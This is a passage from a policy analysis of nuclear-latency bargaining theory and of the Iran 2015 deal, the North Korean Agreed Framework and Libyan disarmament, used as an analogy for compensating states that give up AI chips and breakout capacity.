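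How much the rival must pay depends on the cost of building. If building cost 25 a year, the state would not build, and its rival could pay nothing. If it cost close to zero, the rival would have to pay nearly 20 and would gain almost nothing from the deal. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), a blog post about an early version of Spaniel's paper, points out that a state can benefit from a high cost of building. The state does best when building is affordable but unattractive.

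In this model, the rival keeps paying because the state could restart. If the state shipped out so many chips that rebuilding would cost 25 a year, its rival could stop paying the next year, so the state would need to receive most of its compensation before the chips left. According to the abstract of Spaniel's Stanford FSI talk, *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (2016), one reason a state may build nuclear weapons despite the bargains available to it is that it expects to lose the ability to build them. A government that expects export controls to cut off its chip supply may be in a similar position.

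The model assumes that nobody can build in secret, which the blog post notes is an important simplification. If a state could, it might take the 12 a year and build anyway. Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe modelled a rival that sees a state's nuclear programme only imperfectly. Without a deal, the rival watches and waits, and attacks when the state seems close to a bomb. Sometimes the state succeeds before the rival notices, and sometimes the rival attacks a programme that was less advanced than it looked. Both mistakes are easy to imagine in AI, where a large training run may look much like ordinary commercial computing.

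In *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018), Bas and Coe found that the two sides can make a deal only if there would otherwise be a costly conflict, and that a deal is most likely when the state's nuclear programme is either rudimentary or believed to be close to success. Sanctions can enforce an early deal, but a late one needs the threat of immediate conflict and must be more generous to the state. They found support for these predictions in the history of nuclear deals.

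The prospect of better terms later can prevent an early deal. Suppose a laboratory's government could be paid 30 now, or 60 in two years if the programme is then close to success and nothing otherwise. Leaving aside interest and the cost of continuing, the government will refuse the 30 if it thinks the programme has a better than even chance of getting that close. Payers who want an early deal would have to offer more now, or convince the state that no better offer is coming.

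This seems to contradict Volpe, who puts the best bargaining position in the middle of the range, but the difference may be partly one of labels. Producing fissile material is among the hardest steps towards a bomb, so a state that has just learned to do it may already count as close to success in Bas and Coe's terms. They still disagree about what happens after that step. Volpe expects the returns to diminish as a programme advances, while Bas and Coe expect late deals to be more generous than early ones, even though a harsher threat enforces them. For AI, much may depend on whether the payers have a threat that works at short notice.

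### Statistical studies of latency

Statistical studies have mostly asked how latency affects a state's security, and less often what the state receives for giving it up. In *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017), Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark treated states as latent if they had facilities to enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium, and compared measures of latency with military and bargaining outcomes. They concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They found no significant link between latency and being the target of a military dispute, but latent states were more likely to face American sanctions and to start disputes themselves.

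Matthew Fuhrmann takes a more favourable view in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*. He describes three ways an unarmed state might discourage an attack. It can threaten to build weapons if another state provokes it, or threaten to build them during a war and strike back later. Its enemies may also doubt that it is really unarmed. Fuhrmann thinks latency can make a state safer, but he sees many obstacles.

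If Mehta and Whitlark's result carried over to AI, keeping chips would be worth less to the renouncing state than the floor formula assumes, because sanctions would take away part of the benefit. The state should then ask for less to give them up. But that is a lot to infer from the nuclear data. *Atomic Ambiguity*, a study of latency and cooperation, counts only 31 states that have ever been latent, and many of them differ in other ways that affect conflict. A state may build an enrichment plant because it already has dangerous enemies, in which case the plant did not cause the hostility.

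Measurement is another weakness. A study that records only whether a state has a plant cannot distinguish a breakout time of two months from one of two years. In *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* (2010), Scott Sagan complained that even the most sophisticated studies had too often used misleading measures. Whitlark and Mehta (2019) still wrote that very little was known about latency.

### Whether keeping more means being paid less

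A state that keeps more breakout capacity will accept a lower minimum payment, but the price the two sides agree on may not be lower, because that capacity also gives the state leverage.

In the earlier model, a state with a breakout time of 26 months has lost 54 of an option worth 100 and keeps 46. It can collect that remaining value by restarting or, as Spaniel's work suggests, by taking payments not to restart. If those payments came to the full 46, the payers would spend 100 in total, 54 at signing and 46 later, which is the same as the floor price for complete dismantlement. Keeping more latency would lower the payment at signing but raise the later payments by the same amount.

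Payers who foresee this will want the state to keep less breakout capacity. At a breakout time of six months, the promise is worth only 49 to them, so they would refuse a deal that might eventually cost 100. They would need a breakout time of at least thirteen months, when the most they would pay reaches 100. A real state would probably extract less than the full amount, since restarting is expensive and the payers might catch it. The agreement could fix every payment in advance, but the state could still threaten to leave.

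Comparisons between real deals therefore need care, because the states that kept the most capacity may also have received the most compensation, as the better-equipped state did in the earlier model.

### Making a promise of restraint believable

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. In their scenario the United States keeps building AI rather than renouncing it, but it has the same difficulty as a renouncing state in making a credible promise not to use an advantage later.

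Two problems arise when a renouncing state keeps its chips. The *power shift problem* is that a penalty that looks large today may look small to a state that has gained an enormous advantage. A deposit of 20 that the state would forfeit by restarting will not deter it if it expects a breakout to be worth 200. The *type shift problem* is that a government's aims can change, either because new people take office or because the same people want different things once they have more power. Today's cabinet cannot guarantee that the next one will share its aims.

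Making a promise publicly is a familiar way to create a penalty for breaking it. Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough here. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if it benefited the United States. To reassure the adversary, the penalty would have to exceed what even an aggressive government expected to gain from breaking the promise. Otherwise, such a government could pretend to be restrained until it was strong enough to stop pretending.

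An alternative is a *foreclosure guarantee*, an action that makes a promise difficult or impossible to break later. Shipping chips abroad comes close to this for a renouncing state. It deals with both problems, because a later government with worse intentions would still lack the chips. But it also takes away the state's insurance, so the payers would have to provide a comparable guarantee, such as paying before the chips leave.

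Patell and Guest think that the United States would find it hard to demonstrate restraint if everyone were certain it would gain an overwhelming advantage. Realistic uncertainty makes this easier, since adversaries may doubt that such an advantage is possible, or that the United States would use it against them. A modest increase in their confidence in US restraint might be enough to prevent a war. The promise of restraint need only be believable until the strategic situation changes. Payers could accept a renouncing state's promise on similar terms. If they trusted it for three years and used that time to cut their response delay from fourteen months to five, they would have less to fear from whatever capacity the state still had at the end.

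## Iran: bargaining over a breakout time of one year

In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. The other parties were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The Americans wanted Iran to need at least a year to produce the material for one bomb, and on that condition they let it keep thousands of centrifuges. The United States left the agreement in 2018. Iran and the United States have since been through two wars and several rounds of talks, and they are still arguing over much the same enrichment capacity.

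### How centrifuges and stockpiles set a breakout time

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the type of atom that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. A bomb usually needs about 90 per cent uranium-235. Raising the share of uranium-235 is called enrichment. Engineers turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in centrifuges, which push the heavier atoms outwards. One centrifuge raises the share only slightly, so a plant links many of them in chains called cascades.

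Engineers measure the effort in separative work units, or SWU. The time to make one bomb's worth of material is roughly:

months = 12 × SWU needed ÷ (centrifuges × SWU per centrifuge per year)

The 2015 agreement, contained in full in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, allowed Iran to enrich uranium at Natanz with 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, its oldest model. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* assumes that each centrifuge produces 0.79 separative work units (SWU) a year and that enriching natural uranium for one bomb takes about 4,000 SWU. Together, the 5,060 centrifuges would produce just under 4,000 SWU a year, which gives a breakout time of about twelve months.

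Starting from partly enriched uranium is much faster because most of the unwanted atoms have already been removed. About one atom in 140 is uranium-235 in natural uranium, compared with about one in 29 in uranium enriched to 3.5 per cent. The Wisconsin Project calculates that, starting with 1,053 kg of this enriched material, reaching weapons grade takes only 955 SWU. The same 5,060 centrifuges could do that in 2.9 months.

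The agreement also limited Iran's stockpile to 300 kg of uranium gas enriched to at most 3.67 per cent, because starting with enriched uranium shortens a breakout. This stockpile is a little over a quarter of what a bomb would take. If Iran used it first and then switched to natural uranium, the breakout time would fall from twelve months to a little over nine. A real breakout would take longer than the formula gives, because the formula ignores the time needed to prepare and restart machines.

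Other analysts reached twelve months with different inputs. In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the United Nations' nuclear inspection agency, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), assumed that a bomb takes 5,000 SWU and that each of the latest IR-1s produces 1 SWU a year. The higher requirement and the higher output cancel out. Combining 4,000 SWU per bomb with 1 SWU per machine gives nine and a half months, and combining 5,000 with 0.79 gives fifteen.

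Iran had a reason to describe its centrifuges as weak, because it could then keep more of them. According to the Washington Institute's *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink*, Tehran put each machine's output at 0.66 SWU a year, while Washington assumed between 0.9 and 1.0. But the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation had publicly claimed an output that Heinonen and his co-author, Simon Henderson, convert to 1.3. They concluded that the real breakout time might be seven or eight months. That estimate fits the formula if Iran also returned to service the 1,044 centrifuges it kept at a second site, Fordow.

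### What Iran gave up and what it kept

Before the 2015 agreement, Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed and a breakout time of two to three months. An interim deal in 2013 stopped it from enriching uranium above 5 per cent and required it to dilute or convert its 20 per cent material, as the Arms Control Association's *APPENDIX C* shows. The 2015 agreement cut the number of installed centrifuges to 6,104, including those at Fordow. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, says the agreement also cut the uranium stockpile from 10,000 kg to 300 kg.

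Iran kept its engineers and a working enrichment plant, and it could continue limited research on better centrifuges. It put its surplus centrifuges into storage at Natanz, where inspectors monitored them, and did not have to destroy them. The limits ran from January 2016 and had different end dates.

| Limit | Duration | Due to end |
|---|---|---|
| 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz | 10 years | January 2026 |
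| Enrichment to at most 3.67% and a stockpile of at most 300 kg | 15 years | January 2031 |
| No enrichment or nuclear material at Fordow | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Monitoring of the main centrifuge components | 20 years | January 2036 |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years | January 2041 |

The breakout time would not have stayed at a year for the whole agreement. From the end of the eighth year, Iran could build up to 200 centrifuges a year of each of two advanced models, at first without rotors. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran Deal Analysis* calls this a "surge capacity" for when the first limits ended. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* argues that further limits would have held Iran's overall capacity steady until year 13, but the Wisconsin Project expected breakout time to decline after year ten.

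The number of centrifuges Iran would be allowed to keep rose during the talks. According to FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), a critical essay from an American think tank, the Obama administration first proposed a limit of 1,500 and then reportedly moved to between 4,000 and 6,500. The cap on the stockpile of low-enriched uranium made this possible, because Iran could keep more centrifuges and still need longer to make enough material for a bomb. By the Wisconsin Project's figures, 1,500 centrifuges with plenty of low-enriched uranium would have needed just under ten months, while 5,060 with no stockpile would have needed twelve.

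That exchange suited both sides, but Iran could easily rebuild its stockpile. On the same figures, the 5,060 centrifuges could bring the stockpile from 300 kg back to a bomb's worth of low-enriched uranium in six or seven months. The cap protected the other parties only while inspectors could see the uranium accumulating and those parties were willing to respond.

### What Iran received

Iran's main benefit from the deal was the end of nuclear-related sanctions. The Security Council cancelled its earlier sanctions resolutions but kept some restrictions. The European Union again allowed its companies to buy Iranian oil, insure Iranian cargoes and deal with Iranian banks. The United States stopped punishing foreign companies for much of the same business and allowed the sale of passenger aircraft to Iran.

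Iran also received compensation in kind. It could exchange surplus enriched uranium for natural uranium. It had to disable the core of an unfinished reactor at Arak, which could have produced plutonium, the other material for bombs, but foreign governments agreed to help it build a safer reactor there. It gave up enrichment at Fordow but could use some of the centrifuges there to make isotopes with Russia.

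Most of the sanctions relief came as a package on the day the IAEA confirmed that Iran had carried out the initial steps. The parties did not tie a separate amount of relief to each centrifuge or kilogram of enriched uranium. After eight years, the European Union was due to end its remaining proliferation sanctions, and Iran was due to seek parliamentary approval for permanent wider inspections.

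Estimates of the money released ranged from about $29 billion to $150 billion, mainly because they counted different things. Opponents, including Donald Trump, often cited the higher figure, which was an upper estimate of all Iran's restricted assets abroad. Jack Lew, the US Treasury secretary, put the restricted reserves at a little over $100 billion but said Iran could freely use only about half. More than $20 billion was tied to projects with China, and tens of billions more were in loans that Iranian companies were unlikely to repay. Valiollah Seif, the governor of Iran's central bank, gave a figure of about $29 billion, which counted what the bank and the government could actually use.

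All of these figures leave out future income. If the end of the oil embargo let Iran sell an extra million barrels a day at $50 each, it would earn another $18 billion a year, and the total would exceed Lew's estimate of the usable reserves within three years. The reserves were also Iran's own money, so the other governments gave up leverage by releasing them but paid nothing from their own budgets.

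### Why a year seemed long enough

The US government believed that a year would be long enough to detect a violation and respond with diplomacy or force. Heinonen divides the year, like the response window, into time to detect and time to act. He thought inspectors would notice an open breach within about two weeks, and that the IAEA's board would need another week or two to take formal action. If Iran hid the breach, environmental samples would take at least two months to analyse, and a second set another month.

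The agreement's procedures would take more time. Inspectors could wait up to 24 days for access to a suspicious undeclared site. The parties then had 35 days to settle a dispute, and the Security Council had 30 days to vote. If these steps ran one after another to their limits, they would take 89 days. Adding three months of sampling would leave about half of the one-year breakout time.

Half a year is enough time for an air strike but probably not for sanctions to change a government's mind. The Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran in 2006, and Iran did not accept the interim limits until 2013. Sanctions could return automatically, but they would still have needed time to take effect. A breakout time of one year therefore protected the other parties mainly if Iran believed that one of them would use force.

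The Arms Control Association argues that the one-year figure makes the danger look closer than it was. It measures the time to produce material for one bomb, and turning that into a weapon would take several more months at least. Iran would also be unlikely to risk everything on a single untested bomb. However, American intelligence agencies thought that if Iran decided to build weapons, it would probably use secret plants. A breakout time calculated from declared centrifuges does not cover such plants, which is one reason the monitoring of components and ore was due to last longer than the limits on enrichment.

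### The dispute over zero enrichment

Iran says it has a right to enrich uranium. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy but does not mention enrichment, and the United States has long disputed Iran's interpretation. The 2015 agreement left the legal question open. It let Iran enrich, but stated that none of its terms would set a precedent for any other country.

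The economic value of Iran's enrichment plant cannot explain how hard Iran fought to keep it. Iran had one nuclear power reactor, at Bushehr, and Russia had a contract to supply all the reactor's fuel. The Wisconsin Project estimates that Iran would have needed about 126,500 IR-1 centrifuges to produce that fuel itself. The 5,060 it was allowed to operate would have supplied about 4 per cent of it.

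Iran had, however, spent years building the plant and endured sanctions because of it. Economists would call these sunk costs, and because no deal can recover them, they should not affect the minimum a government will accept. They can still affect it politically, since a government that closes the plant has to explain what the hardship was for. In February 2026 Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the insistence on enrichment was "rooted in a desire for independence and dignity", according to The National's *Araghchi insists Iran's right to nuclear enrichment is non-negotiable* (2026). A payment that looks like a reward for surrender may even lead such a government to demand more.

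Critics of the agreement replied that Iran would remain a threat if it could enrich uranium at all. They argued that it could improve its centrifuges while waiting for the limits to expire, then legally shorten its breakout time to less than a year. Heinonen said some advanced models might be ten to twenty times as efficient as the IR-1. If Iran replaced the 5,060 IR-1s with machines ten times as productive, its breakout time would fall from twelve months to about five weeks.

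Defenders of the deal answered that Iran would not give up enrichment entirely for anything the other parties could offer. The Arms Control Association describes the realistic aim as making a breakout more difficult and less attractive. In terms of the earlier model, the least Iran would accept for complete dismantlement was more than the most the other side would offer, so insisting on dismantlement would have meant no agreement.

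Brookings' *Iranian Breakout Timelines in a Comprehensive Deal* defends letting Iran keep even its spare centrifuges. Without spares, Iran would have demanded a factory to replace machines that wore out, and that factory would have helped conceal secret production. Leaving a state more equipment can therefore make cheating easier to detect.

In *Coming Up Short*, a more recent analysis, the blogger strategicsimplicity estimates that once Iran had learned to build advanced centrifuges, removing all its centrifuges and enriched uranium would lengthen breakout time by only about two months compared with the 2015 limits, to six or seven months. The estimate assumes that Iran has replacement centrifuges ready to install, so breakout would take longer if inspectors could find and remove those as well.

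### How Iran used its remaining capacity after 2018

The agreement gave the two sides different remedies. If any participant complained of a serious Iranian breach, the Security Council had to vote on whether to *continue* the sanctions relief, and any permanent member could bring back the old sanctions by vetoing its continuation. Iran had no such mechanism if the United States withdrew sanctions relief, but it had stated in the text that it would treat new sanctions as grounds to stop complying.

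In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the deal and began to restore American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was staying within the deal's limits. The other parties stayed, but many of their companies left Iran to avoid American penalties. Iran had received the main American sanctions relief for about 28 months. If it had expected benefits spread evenly over ten years, it got about a quarter of them. A government that expected to receive only a quarter of what it was promised would ask for a promise of about four times its floor price, and few payers would offer that.

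Iran stayed within the main limits for about a year, then exceeded them in steps. In about eight months, these breaches removed most of the one-year breakout time that the other parties had bargained for. By late February 2020 it was down to 3.8 months, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*.

Iran later brought back advanced centrifuges, which produce three to five times as much as an IR-1, according to the Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout*. The Cipher Brief's *Analysis of Sept 2022 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2022) puts Iran's total capacity by September 2022 at about 16,600 SWU a year, roughly four times what the 5,060 machines could produce. Iran was also enriching to 60 per cent, which leaves very little further enrichment needed to reach weapons grade.

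These steps look more like pressure to restore the payments than a rush to build a bomb, because Iran took them openly and for years stopped short of producing weapons-grade uranium. Its retained capacity let it retaliate for non-payment, but this did not bring the payments back. Talks with the Biden administration failed to restore the agreement, and each step made Iran's promise of restraint harder to believe, as in Volpe's dilemma.

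### The strikes and restored sanctions of 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its non-proliferation obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, while Iran and the United States were still negotiating, and American forces later struck the sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. At the time, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to an IAEA estimate cited by the Saudi newspaper Okaz. If enriched further, that would be enough for about ten bombs.

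In August, Britain, France and Germany used the procedure for restoring sanctions. The Security Council did not vote to continue the relief, and the old UN sanctions returned in late September. Russia and China disputed that this was valid. The procedure was due to expire in October, so the three governments had good reason to use their strongest remedy while they could.

After the strikes, nobody outside Iran could calculate its breakout time with much confidence. The calculation depends on the number of working centrifuges and the amount of usable uranium, and inspectors could no longer verify either. Iran Watch, a Wisconsin Project website, has estimated how fast a secret plant with 3,132 advanced centrifuges could work, but its figures leave out the time to build the plant and prepare the machines.

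### Negotiating positions in 2026

Talks resumed in February 2026. Araghchi said on the record that Iran could never accept zero enrichment. Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, told CBS News that Iran had agreed to give up its stockpile by diluting it and converting it into fuel (Report.az, *Iran agrees to relinquish stockpiles of enriched uranium*, 2026). Iran itself had not announced this concession. An Iranian official had said earlier that the country would export nothing and would continue enriching according to its needs.

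Reports based on unnamed officials went further. i24NEWS's *Iran to propose to US a temporary halt to uranium enrichment* relays a New York Times report that Iran would propose suspending most nuclear activity for three to five years. Iran would then enrich only to 1.5 per cent, for medical research, and would dilute its highly enriched uranium in stages. According to the Russian news site Mail.ru, the Wall Street Journal reported a possible halt of up to three years and a transfer of the stockpile to Russia. The United States reportedly wanted Iran to dismantle its three main sites and hand over its uranium, under a deal with no end date.

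On 28 February, the day after the Omani minister's interview, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A ceasefire followed in April, and in June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war. According to American officials' reading of the draft, reported in AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026), Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and Washington would waive sanctions without ending them permanently. AFP's *Iran Media Says US Draft Deal Includes 60-Day Nuclear Talks* (2026) gives an Iranian account of an earlier draft, in which American sanctions would be lifted completely and the two sides would have 60 days to agree on nuclear issues. The difference between waiving and lifting sanctions matters to Iran because a president can withdraw a waiver, as Trump did in 2018.

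The ceasefire broke down in July. The latest positions, from November, are far apart:

- **Enrichment and the length of a halt.** Iran's foreign ministry said it had no plan to suspend or reduce enrichment for the sake of an agreement, according to Sputnik's *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026). Washington reportedly wants a written guarantee that Iran will not resume it in future. That demand comes from a single unnamed source, whom the Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared* quotes at second hand.
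- **The stockpile.** The same source says Washington wants all of it eliminated. Araghchi said publicly that Iran would negotiate over its 60 per cent uranium but would not send it abroad. The secretary of Iran's security council has repeated this, as RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports.
- **Released funds.** Neither government has confirmed a sum. In April 2025 an Iranian news outlet reported an offer to return temporarily to 3.67 per cent enrichment in exchange for frozen assets and permission to export oil, but that was before both wars.

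Diluting the uranium inside Iran might partly resolve this disagreement, since it would lengthen breakout time without sending anything abroad, but it would not settle the dispute over payment. Araghchi asked what the point would be of an agreement that someone violated two months later, and no amount of sanctions relief would address that concern if the next US president could cancel it.

### What the case can say about price

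Under the 2015 agreement, Iran's breakout time rose from about two and a half months to twelve, and on Lew's estimate Iran gained the use of about $50 billion, or roughly $5 billion for each month added. Seif's figure gives $3 billion a month, and Trump's gives $16 billion. These amounts are not really prices for breakout time, because they leave out the oil income and because Iran was also selling inspections, which made each remaining month worth more to the other side.

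The case is better evidence about what governments can negotiate. They turned a disputed idea of safety into limits on centrifuges and enriched uranium that inspectors could check, and they found a trade between the two that left both sides better off. Negotiators have not secured zero enrichment even after two wars, which supports the view of the deal's defenders about how much enrichment Iran would insist on keeping. It does not prove them right, since the reports from February suggest that Iran might have accepted a halt of several years on some terms.

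It is much harder to say whether one year was the right breakout time. Iran did not attempt a breakout while the agreement was in full effect, so nobody learned whether the other parties would have detected one and responded in time. The agreement began to collapse in 2018, when a new American president rejected terms that his predecessor had accepted. By 2026 Iran had also changed presidents twice and lost its supreme leader. No government was still operating under the 2015 terms when the ten-year limit on centrifuges would have expired. A longer breakout time might have given the other parties more protection after 2018, but Iran would have wanted more in return, and the American withdrawal could have ended that too.

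## North Korea and Libya: keeping the plant until paid, or giving it up first

The 2015 agreement never required Iran to give up enrichment. North Korea in 1994 and Libya in 2003 went much further and promised to end their nuclear weapons programmes completely. North Korea was to keep its plants, shut down and under inspection, until other governments had built it two power reactors. Libya instead let foreign teams remove its equipment within months and received most of its reward afterwards.

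### The schedule agreed in 1994

A reactor running on uranium produces plutonium in its fuel, and a reprocessing plant can separate that plutonium for use in bombs. In 1994 North Korea had a working 5-megawatt reactor, its spent fuel, a partly complete reprocessing plant, and 50- and 200-megawatt reactors under construction. Under the Agreed Framework, its deal with the United States, North Korea would freeze all of this and eventually dismantle the reactors and the plant. In exchange it would receive fuel oil and two light-water reactors, the type that most nuclear power stations use.

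According to *KEDO* (Aoki, 2017), light-water reactors suited the payers because their spent fuel is harder to divert to weapons and because North Korea could not make the fuel itself. The payers were offering far more than compensation for lost electricity, since the new reactors would together generate about 2,000 megawatts, nearly eight times as much as the three reactors North Korea was giving up.

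The steps below come from the text of the agreement (*Agreed Framework Between the United States of America*, Atomic Archive, 1994) and a White House summary of the later supply contract (*KEDO, DPRK Conclude Supply Agreement for LWR Project*, USIA, 1995).

| Point in the schedule | What North Korea would do | What it would still hold | What the payers would still owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month after signing | Freeze its plants under inspection | All the plants and the spent fuel | Both reactors and the oil |
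| During construction | Maintain the freeze and store the spent fuel safely | All the plants and the spent fuel | Both reactors, and up to 500,000 tons of oil a year until one was complete |
| Before key nuclear parts arrived | Account fully for its past plutonium | All the plants and the spent fuel | The nuclear parts, the remaining construction and the oil |
| As those parts arrived for the first reactor | Send the spent fuel abroad | All the plants | The rest of both reactors and the oil |
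| First reactor complete | Begin dismantling | Most of the plants | The second reactor |
| Second reactor complete | Finish dismantling | Its engineers' knowledge | Nothing |

North Korea would have kept all its buildings until it had a finished reactor. Its main early concession was the freeze, which it could reverse by expelling the inspectors. The payers could likewise protect themselves by withholding the nuclear parts, without which the rest of a reactor is useless.

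The reactors were also partly a loan. North Korea was to repay their cost over 20 years without interest, with nothing due in the first three. Discounted at 5 per cent a year, those repayments would have been worth a little under 60 per cent of the cost, so the remaining 40 per cent or so was a gift. Aoki reports that some of those paying for the reactors doubted North Korea would ever repay.

### Late oil and unfinished reactors

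The reactors would cost an estimated $4.6 billion. The United States would not pay that much alone, so it founded the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), a consortium with Japan and South Korea. South Korea offered 70 per cent of the money and Japan about $1 billion, and they hoped other countries would provide the remaining $400 million or so.

The oil caused trouble sooner. In January 1995 the US secretary of state told Congress that he expected the project to cost the United States $20 million to $30 million a year, a figure Aoki calls a vast underestimate. The European Union contributed $15 million a year for five years and received a seat on KEDO's board. Japan financed an account to cover shortfalls, but shipments were still often late.

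In a 1994 letter to North Korea's leader, Clinton promised to "use the full powers of my office" to arrange the reactors and the oil (*US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances*). But he also needed Congress's support (Congressional Research Service, *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994*). Within weeks of the signing, the Republicans, most of whom disliked the deal, won control of both houses. The supply contract let either side charge penalties for overdue payments, but no penalty could have replaced the reactors if those paying for them had abandoned the project.

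The reactors were due in 2003. KEDO poured the first concrete in August 2002, almost eight years after the signing. When it cancelled the project in May 2006, the work was 34.5 per cent complete, according to NTI's *Geumho-Jigu Light Water Reactor Site*. If spending kept pace with construction, the payers had spent about $1.6 billion by then. South Korea and Japan wrote off their losses and kept the nuclear parts, which had never reached North Korea, according to Fox News' *U.S., Japan Formally Kill Off North Korea Nuke Deal*.

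Even if finished, the reactors might have been of little use. Aoki says North Korea's electricity grid could not have handled the output of even one of the two. Upgrading it would have cost more than a billion dollars, which none of KEDO's members wanted to pay. North Korea may therefore have valued the promised reactors at much less than they would have cost to build.

### Secret enrichment and the collapse of 2002

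North Korea had meanwhile begun a secret programme to enrich uranium, another route to the bomb, apparently in the mid or late 1990s. American officials confronted it about the programme in 2002. *Agreed Framework*, an online encyclopedia article, quotes Joel Wit, who coordinated the deal's implementation at the State Department, as saying that the US government had known about the cheating since 1998.

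KEDO's board then stopped the oil shipments, and North Korea expelled the inspectors, according to The Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Nuclear Development Halts "Inter-Korean Light Water Reactor" Project*. In January 2003 North Korea announced it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It later said it had reprocessed its spent fuel, and KEDO suspended work on the reactors that December, according to KEDO's *LWR Turnkey Contract*. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test in 2006.

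Keeping the plants appears to have worked as North Korea intended. Governments that had no diplomatic relations with it supplied oil for about eight years, despite a hostile Congress and constant shortages of money. If North Korea had demolished its plants in 1995, it could have done little about late deliveries except complain. Because it had kept them, it could restart them when the oil stopped altogether.

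The same events also support a much harsher judgement. North Korea collected the oil while secretly building a replacement for the programme it had frozen, and it still had the old programme when the Americans confronted it. The payers lost most of their money and faced a nuclear-armed North Korea a few years later.

The start date of the enrichment programme does not show whether North Korea feared default or never meant to disarm. By the late 1990s the oil was late and the reactors were behind schedule, but nobody had stopped paying. Either kind of government would have had a reason to hedge at that point. North Korea blamed the United States for the rupture.

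Early dismantlement would have left North Korea with no reactor to restart in 2003 and, if the spent fuel had gone too, no plutonium ready to separate. Keeping that capacity therefore made the collapse more dangerous, even if it did not cause it. Dismantlement would not have prevented the secret enrichment, which did not depend on the frozen plants.

The payers did benefit from the freeze, which stopped plutonium production at the declared plants for eight years. North Korea never resumed building the two larger reactors. Years of neglect had probably damaged them, achieving part of what the agreement had left to dismantlement.

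To punish North Korea for its secret enrichment programme, the payers stopped the oil shipments. The oil was their payment for the plutonium freeze, so North Korea then had little reason to maintain it. A separate, smaller penalty for violations outside the freeze might have preserved it, though Congress would probably have found it hard to keep sending oil to a government caught cheating.

### How Libya disarmed

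Libyan intelligence officials approached Britain in March 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, and offered to negotiate over their weapons programmes. According to a former White House official, the United States explicitly offered to end sanctions if Libya verifiably dismantled the programmes. In October, German and Italian authorities stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Muammar Gaddafi's government publicly renounced the programmes on 19 December.

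The removal of Libya's weapons programme was quick. In January 2004 American aircraft took away about 25 tonnes of documents and components, including uranium gas for centrifuges, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Libya's Disarmament and Relations with the United States* (2018). In March, 13 kg of highly enriched uranium went to Russia, and the United States removed five long-range missiles. By September a US official had told Congress that verification was "essentially complete".

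Libya moved first, but it waited only a month after the January airlift for its first benefit, and about nine months after its announcement for most of the sanctions relief. The United States lifted its travel ban in February 2004 and allowed most trade in April. In September it ended most of the remaining sanctions and released frozen Libyan assets. The European Union ended its arms embargo in October, and the United States restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

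Libya was also giving up a very immature programme. It had ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges but received only two, along with parts for others. It had weapon designs from the smuggling network of the Pakistani nuclear official Abdul Qadeer Khan, but the IAEA cited no evidence that Libya had taken steps to build a weapon. According to NTI's *Libya Nuclear Chronology* (2011), Gaddafi claimed in 2009 that Libya had been close to a bomb, but he had good reason to exaggerate what he had given up.

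In the earlier model, Libya's option was probably worth little, so its floor price was low. Sanctions had damaged its economy for decades, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Disarming Libya*, and ending them may have been worth several times that price. Libya is therefore a weak test of whether a state with an advanced programme would disarm before being paid.

Libya soon had little left to withhold. In November 2009 it unexpectedly stopped a shipment to Russia of its last highly enriched uranium, 5.2 kg in spent fuel, but let it leave a month later. If Libya meant the delay as pressure, this was one of its last chances to use its nuclear programme that way.

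### What other governments learned from Libya

Civil war broke out in Libya in February 2011. In March the UN Security Council authorised military intervention to protect civilians, and NATO enforced a no-fly zone until rebels killed Gaddafi in October. The United States and Britain, which had negotiated Libya's disarmament, took part in the bombing. Britain had pledged in 2006 to seek help from the Security Council if another state attacked Libya with chemical or biological weapons, but the pledge did not cover conventional air strikes.

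North Korea's foreign ministry responded on 22 March 2011 by calling Libya's nuclear dismantlement "a mode of aggression" in which the United States had used "sweet words" about security and better relations to disarm the country. The partisan American newspaper Workers World quotes the statement in *Koreans say Libya proves need for strong defense*. *U.S. dismisses N. Korea's claim Libya's nuke abandonment led to bombings* (Hwang, 2011) reports that the State Department rejected a connection between Libya's disarmament and the bombings that same day.

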